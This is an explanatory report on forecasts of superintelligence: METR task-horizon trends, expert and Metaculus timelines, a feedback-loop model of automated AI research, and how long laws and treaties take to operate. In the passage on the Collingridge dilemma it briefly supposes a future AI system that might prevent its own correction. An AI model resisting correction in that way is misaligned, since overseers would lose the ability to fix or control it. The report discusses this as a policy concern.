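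By spring 2026 the best models failed so few of METR's tasks that their limits were hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 60. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR published an estimate of around 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

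METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from The Information, a technology news site. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks ease the problem of the 16-hour ceiling, though METR has to estimate how long many of them take people. As the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) puts it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

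Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are ordinary parts of research.

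Another reason for caution is that extending the trend in a straight line assumes that each doubling of task length makes tasks harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found otherwise. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may have come from using task length to measure difficulty. The latest measurements are well above that range, where Fithian's correction matters less.

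### Extending the trend

The wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target task length to the current one. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000, so from 16 hours in March 2026, a one-month task is 3.4 doublings away and a one-year task is 7.0. The table also includes estimates starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

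| Starting point | Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | Late 2027 | End of 2029 |

A time horizon of 16 hours in March would have grown to a little over 40 hours by early September if it doubled every four months, but to only about 28 if it doubled every seven. Astra's result of a working week therefore fits the four-month rate better. This is weak evidence, because METR changed its tasks in between and 16 hours was at the edge of what the old test could measure.

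Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the dates only modestly. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes two doublings, which is eight months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one.

The forecast dates change much more when AI is measured on real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, he calculated that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for similar models were 33 and 41 times longer. If the task length at 80% success started at 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach one year in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, and in spring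 2034 if it doubled every seven.

Naam thinks even those dates are too early, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks that needed two to four hours of human work in March. By October they completed 35% of tasks that needed four to eight hours. Agents were therefore more successful at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). AI thus seems to be improving quickly at real work, but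 from a much lower level than METR's tests suggest, and its reliability is improving more slowly than its ability to succeed occasionally.

### Why a one-year horizon would not be superintelligence

If a model reached a 2,000-hour time horizon in 2028, it would succeed half the time on tasks like METR's that take a competent person a year of work. That alone would not make it superintelligent, because a superintelligence has to far outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

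METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, more like freelancers than employees who have worked on the code for years. According to Naam, someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the fast rate.

METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found that time horizons showed similar exponential growth but were at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For example, a model could have a one-year horizon in programming and a one-hour horizon in another important field.

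Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so artificial, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His criticism is strongest against the exact number of hours. It explains less well why newer models keep beating older ones on the same tasks, a pattern that would be visible whatever time METR assigned to each task. A more basic difficulty, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees of temperature do, so nobody can say how many more doublings separate a very good programmer from a superintelligence. The gap may not be measurable in hours at all.

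The length of the tasks AI can complete matters for when superintelligence arrives, because AI that could carry out months of AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. The trend in task length is better evidence about when an explosion might start than about when it would finish.

### What the forecasters predict

The AI Futures Project became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. The group later revised its dates. Its December 2025 model, described in Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, put more weight on shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The model's central estimates were May 2031 for an automated coder, a system that develops software almost without human help, and July 2034 for superintelligence. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors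 expected AGI between 2029 and 2032 after comparing *AI 2027* with events in February 2026. Naam counts their more recent updates among the forecasts that again point to a fairly early date.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Under its demanding definition, AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80%, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, then, the experts' median date is later than 2050.

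On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system must pass a few tests, including an exam and an old video game. The stronger one must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

Companies announce goals more often than probabilities. For example, OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot tell from such a target how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

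| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 |
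| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Much of this spread comes from differences in what each forecast predicts, shown in the second column. On Metaculus, a stricter definition adds four years. In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence arrives three years after the automated coder. The dates span 22 years, but no two forecasters answered the same question, so reporting them all as "when AI will overtake us" would be misleading.

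The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definitions are nearly the same. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the group asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many experts do not have a settled date in mind.

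Definitions explain only part of the difference between forecasts, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a date for AGI about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for its stronger system, even though the institute's definition, unlike Metaculus's, doesn't require the AI to handle robots. Some of that gap must come from the institute's requirement that AI master every desk job, and some from real disagreement about the speed of progress.

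These dates are also an imperfect measure of the time institutions have to prepare, because only one of them is for superintelligence. People asked simply when AGI will arrive may also allow for wars, recessions or regulation in their answers. If they already expect governments to intervene, their dates overstate the time available.

### How good have the forecasts been?

The *AI 2027* team found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario. If the scenario is stretched to match, an event set for December 2027 would happen in about April 2029. *AI 2027* had presented 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, and some team members expected it later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The most likely single year can come well before the median, because the remaining probability can be spread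 over many later years. Readers who took 2027 as the team's central estimate misread it, although the title made that mistake more likely.

Other forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. At the start of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only a month after her forecast. METR's November result, about a working week, is close to the top of her range. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its own panel also substantially underestimates progress.

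METR's November study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was again faster than forecasters had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz considers the pace METR found several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast nine months before.

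Company leaders also have a mixed record. In January 2026 Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI that could handle most software engineering from start to finish. In October, agents at OpenAI completed only a quarter of one demanding kind of coding task on their own. Anthropic's figures may be better, but with a month left in the twelve, his forecast looks too early.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests and to overestimate how soon it would do whole jobs without help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same contrast when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capability. Which error matters more for forecasting superintelligence depends on whether AI research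 is more like a test or a job, and OpenAI's data suggest that it resembles both.

### The case for later dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, predicts in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI will not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. He adds that many recent gains came from attaching conventional software tools to language models, and that these methods suit programming better than most other work.

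METR responds to the point about reliability by noting that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. If that continues, demanding more reliability will delay each milestone but not prevent it. Naam's slower figures from inside OpenAI are the best evidence that the trend might not continue.

In a September 2026 interview with Alliancy, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right about models that only predict text. But developers are already combining language models with other methods, as Marcus himself says, and a law against superintelligence would have to cover any design that worked. If LeCun is right, superintelligence is less likely to arrive soon mainly if the missing ideas are hard to find, and AI that helps with research could shorten the search.

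Another objection is that developers are running out of room to improve models with little extra compute. They have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. At first this used little compute. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in a series on AI and compute, has predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

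METR's measurements showed no slowdown by November 2026. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup in Anthropic's progress, so other sources of improvement may partly offset slower growth in compute. But compute was still growing throughout, and nobody has tested what happens when it levels off. Even the author who expected a slowdown put the median date for AGI only about three years away.

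A second and seemingly more serious limit is that reinforcement learning needs a way to check success automatically. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Progress may not have sped up at all in fields where good work is hard to define. METR's November results on judgement fit this explanation, as does the uneven performance at OpenAI, where agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but far fewer of the harder ones. If developers do not find a way around this limit, AI could become superhuman at programming and proofs years before it outperforms the best people at strategy or persuasion. Such an AI would not yet be superintelligent by the definition used here, although it could be dangerous long before it was.

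Sceptics have a stronger case against superintelligence arriving in 2027 or 2028 than against it arriving in the 2030s. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's original study did not support the claim of AGI within five years and counted against the most aggressive forecasts. The task horizons METR measures have since grown faster than that study's long-run trend. To show that arrival before 2040 is very unlikely, a sceptic would need evidence that progress on judgement and reliability will stay slow for more than a decade, which four years of rapid change do not provide.

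### Planning with a distribution instead of a date

A government that plans around a single arrival date for superintelligence will probably plan badly. If it aims to be ready by the median date, it accepts a 50% chance of being late. It would do better to estimate how likely superintelligence is to arrive in each period, and to ask what preparations it would wish it had made if that happened.

Suppose preparation takes five years. A government that starts in January 2027 will be ready in January 2032, but if it first waits five years for better evidence, it will be ready in January 2037. Starting early determines whether the government is ready in time only if superintelligence arrives between those dates. Suppose its advisers put the chance of that at 10% and think a much later date is more likely.

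Starting to prepare five years early might cost an extra $10 billion, because some of the work would be out of date before anyone needed it. Suppose that superintelligence would do $1 trillion more damage, on average, if institutions were unprepared, and that there is a 10% chance that the early start determines whether they are prepared. Starting early would then prevent an expected $100 billion of damage, and it would break even if the chance were only 1%. These figures are invented, but starting early is worthwhile across a wide range of them, because it costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

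The same 10% does not by itself justify delaying AI. If holding back development for those five years cost the economy $500 billion, the cost would exceed the expected saving of $100 billion. A higher probability or a larger harm could reverse that result, and someone who counts the possible loss of all future generations would put the harm far above $1 trillion.

Preparation alone also doesn't help if superintelligence arrives before January 2032, because the work would still be unfinished. To be ready for an earlier arrival, the government has to prepare faster or delay superintelligence. Several of the dates in the table fall before January 2032, so a government that takes those forecasts at all seriously needs to know how it could slow development at short notice, even if it hopes it won't have to.

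## How much warning would there be once AI automates AI research?

The amount of warning would depend largely on the gap between AGI and superintelligence. AGI could by definition do most of what AI researchers do, so its arrival would be the clearest sign that superintelligence might follow. If the gap is ten years, a government can wait for AGI, study it and then legislate. If the gap is six months, a country that needs two years to pass and staff a new law has to start 18 months before AGI exists to be ready before superintelligence arrives, while experts still disagree about whether AGI is coming. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, superintelligence arrives a little over three years after an automated coder. Any such estimate depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further AI research.

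### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025) present a simple model of this process in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They suppose that AI takes over all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress must then come from software, which here means algorithms, training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware.

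Better AI software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, and if the one after takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

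Eth and Davidson sum up the contest in one number, *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much research the AI systems can do on the fixed chips, and *R* the total research done so far. The model has two parts.

- *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*, which is just the definition of *r*.
- *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*, because the AI systems do all the research.

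It follows from the first part that the percentage growth rate of *A* is *r* times that of *R*. The growth rate of *R* is proportional to *A*/*R*, and *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), so

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.82 at *r* = 1.4, so doublings get faster, and about 1.35 at *r* = 0.7, so they get slower. The table uses Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure of one month for the first doubling after full automation. They guess that software currently doubles about every three months.

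| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. If it takes only about five, superintelligence could arrive within a year of AGI even if progress is slowing down. At *r* = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, starting from systems that could already do AI research. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI capacity grows today from software and hardware combined. A government that froze the supply of chips when AGI arrived could therefore still face a year of progress at about today's pace.

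When *r* is above 1, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. *r* has to fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no particular reason for those limits to lie just above human ability, but the model cannot show where they are.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, measuring research by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning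 needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these kinds of software have little in common with a modern language model.

Eth and Davidson adjust the figures twice, largely by judgement. They first raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because the measurements leave out new capabilities and improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more compute each year during the period the data cover. They put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, if hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows the process.

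In the table, ten doublings take anywhere from three months to 85 years for values between 0.5 and 2. That range is too wide to be useful for scheduling, but it does make a gap of less than a year a serious possibility. Companies would probably also keep adding chips, which would make progress faster than the model predicts.

### What could slow the loop

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

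Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But the benefits of some algorithms appear only at large scale. If most future improvements are like this, automated researchers could discover excellent methods and then have to wait for enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute, and it was inconclusive. A compute shortage could therefore plausibly slow progress, but nobody knows by how much.

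Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the unimproved process accounts for most of the remaining compute. They expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results, such as making existing code run faster, and least with choices such as a model's basic design.

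Several prominent researchers think AI agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit, according to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). METR found some evidence for this when it tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The models started from a highly optimised program with few easy improvements left. Automated researchers would soon be in the same position if they used up the easy improvements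 in their own software.

Partial automation can still speed up research a great deal. If AI could do 95% of the tasks, human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much attention.

Training time is the third brake, since developers may take months to train a new model from scratch. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for making the models more capable. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from automated research to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. An institution that would otherwise have five months to prepare could then have as many as 15.

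The loop might also work but produce AI that is highly capable in only a few fields. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow automated AI research. He notes that the industry once searched for general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in fields such as programming and mathematics, more likely in the near term than a broad one. If the acceleration is narrow, superintelligence would come later than the model implies. But employment and growth figures might hardly move, so a government waiting for economic signs of an acceleration could miss it. A narrow system might also discover a general method of learning, and the acceleration could then become broad with little warning.

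### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He can see data that outsiders cannot, but he was also arguing for a policy that depends on the claim.

Company figures show that AI now does much more of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues collect further figures. The amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from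 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models did the rating.

None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. An engineer who merges eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as much progress, and a company may spend more on agents because it can afford to.

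Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. For it to happen, the product of three numbers must be greater than 1.

- The first is the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
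- The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The third is how much the score rises as algorithms become more efficient. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1, the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

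These figures imply that a doubling of efficiency now raises research effort by about half. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does everything, so in their model the same doubling raises research effort by 100%. The difference reflects how much research still depended on people and experiments in 2026. It will shrink as companies automate more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% is probably already rising.

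The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their own gains. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and two times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

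Other evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic fits a strengthening loop. But a faster pace can come partly from extra staff and chips, so the finding does not show that the loop would keep accelerating without them. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI show a slower pace and suggest more caution. AI was probably speeding up AI research by the end of 2026, but the loop was probably not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

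### Why outsiders would find out late

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. A chart that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows how much AI its median researcher used, priced in dollars per day. The figure rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI did not give that explanation. If he is right, its researchers had Astra for about five weeks before its release on 3 September and were already using it to build its successors.

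Seeing advances five weeks late matters little when progress is steady, but much more when it is accelerating. In the model with *r* = 1.4 and a first doubling of 30 days, the second doubling takes 25 days, which a careful observer could dismiss as noise. The third takes only 20 and ends on day 75, when the company has good reason to think progress is accelerating. The tenth ends on about day 144, which gives the company 69 days of warning. Outsiders who see each advance five weeks late reach the same conclusion on day 110, and have 34 days. The public model also falls further behind the internal one, from a little over one doubling at first to nearly five by the tenth doubling.

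Some obvious signals would not help regulators much. Many proposed rules rely on counting chips or measuring training compute, but Eth and Davidson point out that rapid software progress would soon make these measures outdated. Full recursive self-improvement is also a poor trigger for emergency rules, because an acceleration could sustain itself while people still did part of the research, and fully automated research could fizzle out if improvements became hard enough to find.

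More useful measures would be how fast algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how companies split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Most of this information is available only to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running AI models. Eth and Davidson propose that companies keep measuring their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders.

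In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes requiring companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, along with a rule that companies admit embedded evaluators. If a regulator received the assessments promptly, it could learn about a new model before its public release. In the example above, it could recover most of the lost five weeks. It would still have only the 69 days the company had, which is too little time to design a new law and set up an agency to enforce it.

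## How long do laws, treaties and inspection systems take?

A regulator with 69 days of warning would have to work with laws and inspectors that already existed. Earlier laws and treaties give a rough idea of how far ahead the work must start. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue two weeks after receiving the proposal, but the treaty banning chemical weapons took more than a decade to negotiate and bring into force. An agreement to hold back superintelligence would probably also be slow, because rival governments would need a way to check on one another.

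### The claim that politics is too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks one or two more years of such progress could produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He judged the government measures of early 2026 to be at least a year behind the technology.

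Amodei's complaint doesn't depend on his forecasts, which have sometimes been too early. Suppose a law takes four years from proposal to enforcement. If models' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) double every seven months, the models the law first applies to will handle tasks more than 100 times as long as models could when it was proposed. If they double every four months, the tasks will be about 4,000 times as long.

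Passing laws faster would solve only part of the problem. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government in 1900 could easily have steered the development of the car, but it could not have foreseen smog or suburbs. By 1970 it knew about both, but millions of people were already driving.

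Amodei has seen the difficulty of writing safety rules early at Anthropic. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, items that turn out to matter little may take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under these rules, independent testers would examine the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control, and the government could block a release.

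This order lets legislators learn before they act, but it requires them to legislate twice. Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes people can correct later, which does not help with a system that might prevent its own correction. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he would not write those rules yet. If they would take years to put in place, waiting is safe only if the danger is still several years away.

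### What the record shows

The table gives five dates for each measure. The last column shows the time from the formal proposal to the start of the main duties or inspections. It counts from the proposal because the date when somebody first recognised a problem is partly a matter of choice.

| Measure | Problem recognised | Proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Main duties or inspections | Proposal to operation |
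|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2020 | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027, after postponement | 6 years 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | May 2023 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | May 2023 | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 | 6 years 6 months |
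| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 | 2 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 13 years 2 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| China's rules on generative AI | November 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
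| US bank rescue | September 2008 | September 2008 | October 2008 | October 2008 | October 2008 | 38 days |

The first date for the EU is that of the European Commission's white paper on AI. For the two American states, it is that of the Statement on AI Risk, and for the Montreal Protocol, it is that of the paper in which Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone.

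The EU's AI Act fell behind the technology while legislators were still working on it. The Commission's 2021 text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the European Parliament and the member states had to add such rules during the negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025. A different part of the Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies were supposed to meet detailed technical standards for these uses by August 2026, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. The EU postponed the deadline to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The law postponing these duties took only eight months to pass.

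The legislators had finished their part by 2024, so the later delay came from technical work. That is a bad sign for a law on superintelligence, because nobody yet has a test for adequate human control of a superintelligence. Standards for hiring software are tedious to write, but experts broadly know what such software does.

California moved faster, partly because SB 53 was a second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the process took 23 months instead of 12. SB 53 also requires less of companies, which must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but do not need permission to train or release a model.

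Treaties have an extra stage because they bind only the countries that join, and usually a minimum number must join before they take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. Diplomats spent the four years after it was signed preparing an inspectorate, and the last declared stocks were not destroyed until 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect sooner, but France and China did not join until 1992. Iraq, a member under inspection, was found in 1991 to have been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, and governments did not agree on a model for wider inspection rights until 1997.

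These nine cases are not a random sample, because all of them became law or entered into force. Failed proposals have no completion time to count, and including them would make governments look slower. But the negotiators of the slow treaties mostly had no deadline, and they might have finished in five years if they had thought that was all the time they had. The table is therefore a better guide to how long governments usually take than to how fast they could act.

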